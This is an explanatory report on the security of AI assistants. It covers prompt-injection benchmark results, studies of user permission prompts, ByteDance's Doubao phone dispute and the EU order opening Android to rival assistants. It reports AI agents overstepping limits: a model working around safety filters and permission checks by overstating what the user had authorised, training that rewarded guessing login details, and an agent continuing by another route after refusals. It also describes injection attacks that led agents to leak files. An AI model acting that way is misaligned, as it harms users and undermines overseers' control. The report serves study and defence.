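Gray Swan also maintains a fixed benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on several models. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 4.1 per cent when the agent controlled a screen, 0.3 per cent in coding and zero when it used other tools. Among the non-Claude models that Anthropic lists, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 per cent, and most others fell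 between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards and the others as offered to the public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that it was more likely than earlier models to follow hostile instructions in text that users had pasted in. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures no longer describe its latest model.

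OpenAI's figures from August concern GPT-5.6, which is also no longer its newest model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded in 2.9 to 3.8 per cent of attempts, depending on the version. When the attacker addressed one version directly, as a user would, the rate was about 0.05 per cent. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company used its own attacks and environments.

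Progress since 2025 is large but hard to measure exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 33.6 per cent with ten. Fable 5.1's figures on Gray Swan's current benchmark are 0.1 and 0.7 per cent, but Gray Swan has changed the scenarios and attacks, which can shift scores considerably. In July 2026, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, after the comparison gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began to include answers from fallback models.

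### A small rate over many attempts

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try again. If every attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent.

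Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance against every agent and task, or that attempts always succeed in one situation in 100 and never in the other 99. In the second case, 100 attempts against a randomly chosen situation have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but the formula gives 63 per cent. The formula overstates this chance whenever success rates differ between situations and stay fixed over time.

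Measured results show this clustering. With a 4.7 per cent chance of success per attempt against Opus 4.5, the formula gives about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the benchmark result was 63 per cent. In the screen-control test of Opus 5 with thinking, all five successful attacks fell in a single scenario. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any of the 14 scenarios, the odds against all five falling in the same one would have been about 38,000 to one.

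However, an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt, and a formula based on the first attempt's rate underestimates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. To test the browser agent it launched with Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a program that tried and combined known attack techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. Outside a test, failed attempts may alert the victim or the company and end the series early. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, so a system card is more useful when it reports the measured result after many attempts than when readers have to calculate it from the result of one.

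If an attacker sends a hostile email to a thousand people and it succeeds against 1 per cent of assistants, there will be ten victims on average, whether or not the results are independent. But if those people use the same assistant and ask it similar things, the attack will tend to succeed or fail against them together, so one wording may produce no victims and another may produce hundreds.

### Beyond the test environment

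Emulators and test accounts let researchers study dangerous actions without hurting anyone, but they leave out the permissions of a real device. Testing a language model in an emulator doesn't show how Siri or Gemini would behave with the access that Apple, Google or a phone manufacturer has given it. A real phone also holds years of messages, several payment methods and apps the researchers never installed. Attacks with the same success rate could disclose a few calendar entries on one phone and empty a bank account on another.

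Testing a model without the protections that products add can overstate the risk to users. In Anthropic's browser test of 110 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten without safeguards. None succeeded with a product setting called auto mode, which checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. That result doesn't rule out a small risk, because if 2.7 per cent of all such scenarios were breakable, a sample of 110 would still include no breakable ones about one time in 20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

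Most of these tests also leave out the user, giving the agent one clear request and then letting it run alone. In practice, a person might notice something odd and stop the agent, or approve a harmful step without reading it. Users also give the assistant hostile text themselves, and a test that places such text only in web pages and emails would not detect problems like Opus 5.5's weakness to pasted text.

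For OS-integrated assistants, the largest omission from these tests is the user who asks for something a platform forbids. Injection tests are designed to treat the user's request as legitimate. Misuse tests include harmful users but concentrate on serious abuse. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer-use tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 86 per cent of them, and Opus 5 refused 94 per cent. Neither kind of test covers a request to order dinner through an app whose terms ban automation. To score the assistant's response, researchers would first have to decide whether it should obey the user or the app, and phone makers and app makers disagree about that.

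Agents sometimes cross boundaries without hostile text or an improper request. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic also found that some of its computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related behaviour had spread to environments outside the training set. It removed the faulty environments from future training. None of this would have counted as a failure in an injection test, because the agent had not obeyed an attacker.

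## Studies of whether users can police permissions

Many of the defences described so far leave the final decision to the user. A prompt can ask the user to allow access to data, to allow an action, or to confirm that the action is what they meant. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to read their invoices and to email their accountant, but not want it to send the particular file of invoices it is about to send. Most of the older research on phones concerns access to data.

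### Attention to Android's permission lists

In 2011, Android listed the permissions an app requested on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42 per cent did not know that permissions existed.

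The survey also showed each person three permission warnings and asked what each one allowed. Only 3 per cent got all three right. The questions were hard because people had to know, for example, that permission to read a calendar does not include permission to edit it. The researchers themselves had to correct their answer on camera access after discovering that any app could already view or edit the photo library.

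Most survey respondents said they had cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only five people in the laboratory group (20 per cent) could give details. Felt and colleagues thought this attentive minority might protect others by writing warnings in app reviews. Reviews help less with an AI assistant, because its permission requests depend on what its user has asked it to do that day.

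### Answering by reflex

Phones have since largely moved to asking for permission when an app needs it. This makes requests easier to understand but also more frequent, which encourages habituation, where people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. A person who has approved forty harmless requests may approve the next without reading it.

Coding agents, which write software and ask users before running commands, provide records of permission decisions in real use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. They may find plans easier to judge because plans describe the work they asked for, or the plans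 may have been wrong more often.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But the rate was low even at the start, so repetition explains only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

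Many people turn permission prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing cause in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

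Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

In 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia asked users every week to reauthorise apps that recorded the screen, and people quickly tired of it. Apple made the prompts monthly before launch, then reduced them again for apps in regular use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency*. Repeated prompts can alert users to an app they have forgotten, but each needless one makes the next easier to dismiss. Under a rule like Apple's, an assistant that someone used every day would produce few reminders,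 however much it could see.

### Letting software answer for the user

If people tire of permission prompts, software might learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They examined only the agent's access to data, not its actions.

The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant for tasks in eight areas, including health, travel and finance. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". Five scenarios included data the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants that this might happen.

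The researchers considered a choice appropriate if it shared exactly the data the task required, and nobody met that standard every time. People shared unneeded data 78.2 per cent of the time when they mistook it for necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they recognised it as unneeded. They also withheld some data that tasks required, such as Social Security numbers, though they may have had good reasons.

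People were less willing to automate sharing when the assistant mistakenly included unneeded data. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2 per cent in scenarios without such mistakes and 25.6 per cent in scenarios with them. Some of this rise may be because only five scenarios contained mistakes, which gave people fewer chances to pick that option. But the proportion who chose "never share" at least once also rose, from 68 to 78.8 per cent, and fewer chances can't explain that. The mistakes were imaginary, so the study doesn't show how people react when an error loses them money or embarrasses them.

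Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these choices. A language model reads a person's earlier decisions and details such as their age group and attitude to privacy. A second program, like those that recommend films, finds people who made similar choices and passes its most confident predictions to the language model. The team trained and tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only "always" and "never" answers.

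| Earlier decisions available | Requests the system answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| From 1 to 4 earlier tasks | All | 77.7% |
| From 4 to 16 earlier tasks | All | 85.1% |
| From 4 to 16 earlier tasks, confident answers only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

People had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. Without any history, the prediction system did slightly worse. With a full history it did much better, but it still approved 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused. Accuracy was only 59.1 per cent for payment details, where a mistake could be expensive. If the system answered only when it was confident, users would still have to decide about three-quarters of requests themselves.

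Accuracy here means agreement with what the person chose, so a system that learns from someone who overshares will overshare too. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a settled preference.

### Approving actions

A user who lets an assistant read a calendar has not agreed to let it delete events. Decisions about sharing data depend largely on what the data is and who will receive it, but an action may also spend money, affect other people or be impossible to undo. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 69.2 per cent were less willing to allow deletion. The accuracy of a system trained on data-sharing choices is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict whether users would approve a purchase or a message.

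In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 11 actions that its tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

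One group decided on every action and approved 40.3 per cent of the unrequested ones. A second group decided only on actions that a language model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested actions, and approved 46.1 per cent of the unrequested ones. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw.

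The third group's approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others' because its members saw only actions they had chosen to be asked about. But their rules also blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions overall, about 20 percentage points less than in the first group after statistical adjustment. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

An approval outside the original task isn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the suggestion. Yan therefore distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person prefers. Participants didn't risk their own money or messages in the simulation, so they may have approved more freely than they would in real use.

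### Recognising what the user meant

Sometimes a permission request doesn't contain enough information to show whether the action is what the user meant. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to read the invoices and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

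The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people in each group. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
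| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most people would meet in daily life, and people may be less alert when unsafe requests are rare. The best prompt also depends on software that correctly traces what the agent has done, and Hossain and colleagues' version missed about a tenth of the violations in a separate test.

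Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. A user who says no may be rejecting only the method or also its goal, and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't record which. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The person could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

### When a prompt is worth showing

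People disagree about what an assistant should do, and a permission prompt lets each user choose. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study split almost evenly over sharing account credentials, so any fixed rule would have gone against the wishes of many. Prompts also help users catch some serious errors. Yan's first group blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

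Users may also know whether they consented to an action, which software has to infer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes work.

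A product can offer prompts without giving people much control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic review that users could barely see or adjust. With one permission set to "Needs approval", Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking because it had inferred consent from the user's request. An attacker can also exploit a genuine approval, as SafeBreach did when it made a Gemini user's "yes" count as approval for a different action.

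Prompts are therefore most useful for rare decisions with serious consequences, where the system can state the effect plainly and the user knows whether to approve it. They are much weaker as the last defense against an attack. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Human review of the commands it allowed would therefore have stopped about one in twenty, although people might check prompts more carefully if they rarely saw them.

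## The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

The clearest public case of an assistant breaking platform rules with its user's consent began in China on 1 December 2025, when ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153. The phone's built-in assistant could operate other companies' apps at the user's request. Within days, several of China's largest apps were logging the phone's users out or telling them to switch the assistant off. The dispute was about whether the assistant needed the app companies' consent as well as the user's. It did not involve a sandbox failure or instructions planted by an outsider.

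The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and at first only developers and people in the industry could buy it. Its assistant, named after ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, could place orders, manage bookings, track deliveries across several platforms and reply to messages. Other assistants had struggled to do this in China because a few "superapps", such as WeChat and Alipay, each combine payments, bookings and many other services, and tend not to share data with outsiders (Sacks, 2026, *China's Agentic AI Controversy*). For example, if friends choose a restaurant in a WeChat chat, an assistant that can't read WeChat lacks the information it needs to book a table.

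### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

Android records each touch on the screen as an input event and delivers it to the app on display. An ordinary app can generate such events only for its own windows. A program with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can send them to any app, so it can tap, swipe and type anywhere on the phone. Android reserves this permission for software digitally signed by the phone maker. ByteDance therefore needed ZTE to make the assistant part of the system, and couldn't just ask users for the permission as the developer of an accessibility tool would.

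The INJECT_EVENTS permission covers only input. An assistant needs separate access to capture the screen, although some press accounts say INJECT_EVENTS allows that too.

An app has few ways to tell an injected tap from a real one, because both arrive by the same route, on the owner's usual phone, in an account the owner has already logged in to. Sacks reports that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. Developers can look for indirect signs, such as the phone's model, the other software on it, or unnaturally even timing between taps. But hostile software can produce the same signs, as the earlier accessibility research showed. Developers therefore have to choose between letting some thieves through and blocking some customers who willingly handed a task to an assistant.

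### December 2025

By 3 December, M153 owners were reporting that when the assistant tried to run WeChat, the app logged them out and displayed a message about an abnormal login environment. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) also describes pop-up warnings in the Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps, which told users to disable the assistant before continuing. According to Sacks, the shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the assistant.

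WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. Lv and colleagues nonetheless call this a block in their headline. Both descriptions can be right, because an automated fraud check can shut people out even if nobody aimed it at a particular phone. WeChat's statement doesn't settle whether its owner, Tencent, adjusted those checks after the launch. Sacks adds that WeChat users had reported some weeks earlier that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls, so ByteDance may not have been the first company affected.

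ByteDance quickly made concessions. It withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and, on 6 December, finance apps, according to 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. It also limited what the assistant could do in games and in apps that pay rewards for activity. Software running unattended could collect such rewards in bulk or climb a game's rankings.

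Doubao's team denied claims of hacking in a statement on the social network Weibo. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission, but said the assistant could use the permission only if users authorised it. The team also said the assistant would not make payments or complete identity checks on a user's behalf, and would not store screen content in the cloud for training.

### The argument for the user's consent

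Under the rival position, which Chinese lawyers call "dual authorization", an assistant needs permission from both the user and the app. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (冀, 2026) makes the fullest case against it. Suppose a user tells an assistant to find a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou tomorrow morning and book a window seat. The user may lawfully press the search button, but under dual authorization it would be unlawful for the assistant to press it for the user, on the same account, without the app's permission.

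冀 compares the assistant to a human agent, whose authorized acts legally count as those of the person who authorized them. The comparison doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. Under China's personal information law, the right to consent belongs to the person the information is about, and 冀 argues that requiring the platform's consent as well would give companies a veto the statute doesn't contain. Another objection is practical, since an assistant's maker would need permission from thousands of developers, including its own competitors. If developers refused, the people who lost out would include older people booking hospital appointments and disabled people who find an app's screens hard to use.

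An American case has moved in the same direction. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account, and Amazon sued over it in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's systems. According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊赢得法院禁令* (2026), the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. In August, a federal appeals court lifted the order. It reasoned that the user was accessing Amazon and the assistant was the user's tool, according to 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, a report on a seminar at Fudan University's law school. The March order therefore no longer shows that American law requires permission from both the user and the platform.

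The appeal ruling gives ByteDance limited help. The court read a computer-crime statute narrowly because violating it is a crime. Its finding that an assistant probably isn't trespassing doesn't oblige a shop to make its site work for that assistant, and an American court can't decide what Tencent owes ByteDance.

### Fraud, bystanders and advertising

The banks object to the assistant because they can't see who is tapping. If a criminal takes over an assistant that operates a banking app, its taps look like the customer's. 华龙网's *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026), which carries a report by China's state broadcaster, gives this as the companies' first concern, since nobody has settled who is responsible if an attacker infects an authorised assistant or private data leaks. Responsibility is also unclear when an assistant makes a mistake without being attacked. In comments published by Singapore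 Management University, Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist there, raised concerns about accountability when an assistant acts without the user's explicit approval. He was also surprised that ZTE had granted such access without app developers' consent.

A second objection is that WeChat conversations include messages from the owner's friends, who never agreed to the assistant's access. An industry expert whom Sacks cites said that when a task needs planning, the phone uploads a screenshot at each step for processing in the cloud, and that ByteDance neither stores the images nor trains on them. A friend's message can therefore reach ByteDance's servers with only the recipient's permission. The recipient could already show the chat to others, but an assistant can pass on such messages routinely, without the recipient choosing which ones to share.

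In a widely shared video, since removed, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. This doesn't prove that ByteDance broke its promise not to keep screen content in the cloud for training, but it suggests that users could know about that promise and still not know where their bank balance would appear.

Critics of the apps think they are protecting their commercial interests. Varakantham expects assistants to reduce the time people spend in apps, and with it the apps' advertising revenue. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". At the Fudan seminar, a lawyer and a software company's legal chief both described commercial interest as the real reason platforms shut out assistants, though platforms often cite security and fraud prevention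 publicly. The seminar's participants still accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive transactions.

ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which also sells goods. An assistant that chooses where to shop could send customers there, and Sacks mentions a proposal to forbid this under competition law. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Lv and colleagues that phone makers, AI developers and app companies are in a wider struggle over private data. If the law treated the user's consent as sufficient, ByteDance would gain access to its rivals' services without negotiating for it.

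### A second phone and a list of refusals

The successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, received its licence to connect to Chinese networks on 1 September 2026 and went on sale on 16 September from 5,999 yuan. By then ByteDance had released a consumer version of the assistant, but its ability to operate apps was only a beta feature, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus in China’s smartphone* (Ma, 2026). A ZTE executive said the company had spent much of the two months since the phone's debut on safety and compliance.

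On the day the phone went on sale, a reporter tried to use its assistant to publish posts, order food and shop in apps including WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. Every attempt failed, although the assistant could operate ByteDance's own products (每日经济新闻, *“豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

The failures followed from a new set of rules, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Developers can use it to state whether an assistant may operate their app, and can set different permissions for particular pages and actions. After an initial 30-day notice period, ByteDance reversed the default for developers who had not stated a preference.

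| Developer's declaration | From 14 September to 14 October | After the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The assistant may operate the app | The assistant may operate the app |
| None | It may not | It may, as ByteDance opens apps in stages according to risk |
| Refuses | It may not | It may not |

When the period ended, 151 apps were on the list of refusals, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). By late that evening the count was 155, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026), a republished Shanghai Securities News report. WeChat was on the list, so its refusal was now explicit, regardless of what had happened to its users in December 2025. Developers who missed the deadline can still refuse, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

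杨 objects that the new default makes thousands of developers do the work of opting out of something they never requested. Under the opposite default, small developers may never get round to opting in, which would leave assistants with only the biggest apps. The phone maker Xiaomi has chosen the opt-in approach. It offers developers tools for building structured function calls, so its assistant depends on their active cooperation. WeChat also seems to prefer negotiated access. In June 2026, a headline in the newspaper that published *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026) referred to the full opening of WeChat's "A2A" (agent-to-agent) access, in which an assistant communicates with a service's own agent instead of pressing the app's buttons. Three months later, the Doubao assistant still couldn't operate WeChat through the screen.

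The state broadcaster compares SAEP to the protocol that websites use to tell search engines which pages not to copy. Both have the same weakness, since they rely on the software they restrict to obey. SAEP is a platform policy that ByteDance applies to its own assistant, and the INJECT_EVENTS permission still covers every app on the phone. Developers who don't trust ByteDance still need their own checks.

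Those checks can affect people who aren't using the assistant. On the evening of 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had shown them warnings about their device and logged them out. Doubao's team replied the next day that its assistant had not performed any operation on Tencent's game systems. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If the team is right, the game may have reacted to the phone's capabilities and logged out people who were playing without the assistant.

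### China's rules on assistants

Industry contacts told Sacks that Chinese regulators watched the first phone in use before acting. But an industry standards body issued guidelines on the day the phone launched, saying that agents must not imitate a user to get past an app's verification. 杨 describes guidelines from the same month, apparently the same document, as the first to establish dual authorization. They also required agents to identify themselves and to work through standard interfaces.

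The concern extended beyond INJECT_EVENTS to accessibility permissions. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI assistants and found that the assistants used these permissions to read and operate whatever was on the screen without notifying the user. Some assistants turned the access off when a task ended, but others turned it on to book a ride and left it on.

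On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order in China's first unfair-competition case involving an AI agent. 杨 interprets the order as judicial support for dual authorization. In May, three government bodies called for better management of agents' permissions and behaviour. In August, the payment industry's association introduced a self-regulatory code for agents, and work began on a mandatory national standard.

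冀 disputes that any of this makes dual authorization a general rule. Chinese courts developed it to settle particular disputes between competitors, before the legislature dealt with the matter. The unfair-competition law, revised in 2025, forbids a business from using fraud or coercion, or evading or breaking technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. 冀 reads this as a test of how a company behaves that doesn't require it to ask permission first. The wording could still count against ByteDance, because an assistant that disguised its taps to get past an app's checks might well be evading a technical protection, even if its user fully agreed.

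The most direct rule so far is the industry ministry's notice of 6 November 2026, which covers phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent already installed. Its measures include a push for app developers to declare whether they accept calls from agents, according to the state news agency's report, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). Makers must also test how the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (每日经济新闻, 2026). They must report major changes to a device after approval, and each agent should carry a unique identity code.

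The ministry has officially backed developers' declarations, but asking for them doesn't by itself settle what an assistant may do in an app whose developer has made none. ByteDance and 杨 disagree on that point. The identity code might help banks more. If the phone sent the code to the app with each tap, a bank could tell an authorised assistant from its customer and apply different limits to each. If the code stayed in the phone's records, it would help only after something had gone wrong.

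### Motives and consent

The dispute shows that a user's consent was not enough in practice. ZTE could give the assistant access to every app, but it couldn't make WeChat keep serving people who used the assistant. This is evidence that WeChat had the power to refuse, but it doesn't settle whether WeChat was right to do so.

The list of refusals gives no reasons, so it doesn't show the companies' motives. Of the 151 apps, 113 belong to or are affiliated with Tencent, Alibaba, the short-video company Kuaishou or the delivery company Meituan, so a few corporate decisions may account for about three-quarters of the refusals. The list also includes the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao and have an obvious reason to keep it out. But other apps on the list come from banks and telecom operators or are linked to the home-security brand Ezviz, and concerns about unauthorized access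 are plausible in their case.

SAEP lets a shop allow an assistant to search for goods while barring it from the checkout. An app that blocks the assistant entirely gives up that option, which suggests that its owner is worried about more than payments. The owner might fear losing advertising, or might doubt that ByteDance would respect more detailed limits. Alipay offers its own assistant, which can access food delivery and financial services inside its app, so it evidently doesn't object to automation itself. But it can identify and control its own assistant in a way it can't with ByteDance's.

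A commercial motive doesn't make a security argument false. Banks would struggle to recognise a hijacked assistant even if they earned nothing from advertising. A better test is whether a restriction matches the risk that the app's owner cites. Fear of fraud justifies stopping an assistant before it transfers money, but it's a weak reason to stop it comparing prices. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has proposed that the assistant detect high-risk actions and hand control back to the user. A lawyer at the Fudan seminar suggested a similar division between routine errands and the disposal of assets.

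Under such a division, the user's consent would be enough for most errands in the user's own account, and a bank would have a say over transactions where it has to deal with any fraud. Private conversations fit neither category, because neither the phone's owner nor Tencent can consent for a friend whose messages the assistant reads, even when Tencent's refusal protects that friend. One proposal Sacks describes would require phones to process chats and photo albums on the device instead of sending them to the cloud. The assistant could still read the friend's message, but ByteDance would not receive a copy.

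## The European order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to give competing assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The dispute is over whether the maker of an operating system may keep its most powerful permissions for its own assistant, whereas the Chinese dispute was about whether apps could refuse an assistant.

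The order applies the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other companies depend on to reach their customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other providers effective access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features of its operating system that its own services use. The gatekeeper may still protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

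The Commission used its specification procedure, which spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. The measures are legally binding, but the Commission did not accuse Google of breaking the law and cannot impose fines through this procedure, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). On the same day, the Commission issued a separate order requiring Google to share search data with rival search engines.

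### Eleven features

Published accounts differ on how many features the order covers. The European Commission's page for developers, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists eleven. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, counts twelve because it treats access to Google's own apps as a separate feature, while the Commission includes that access under structured function calls.

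| What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|
| Start when the user holds down the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Listen for its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Search the data that apps store on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Use the screen's contents, location and other context to offer unprompted suggestions | Yes |
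| Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Run structured function calls in other apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
| Operate apps by simulated input in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Change system settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Use the AI models built into Android | No |
| Install its own AI models on the phone and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
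| Keep working in the background | No |

Google must provide all this for free, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. A rival's access must work as well as Gemini's, without extra steps for the user, and Google can't reserve it for the phone's default assistant. Currently, only the default assistant can search the shared store of app data, and a phone can have only one default (Scott Morton, 2026, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*). When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

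The main deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

The user has to consent before an assistant gets any of these features. For structured function calls, the developer of the other app must also have made the task available. The Commission's description of simulated input mentions only the user's consent, so it isn't clear that the order lets app companies block an assistant from using it, as many of them blocked Doubao.

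### Who certifies an assistant

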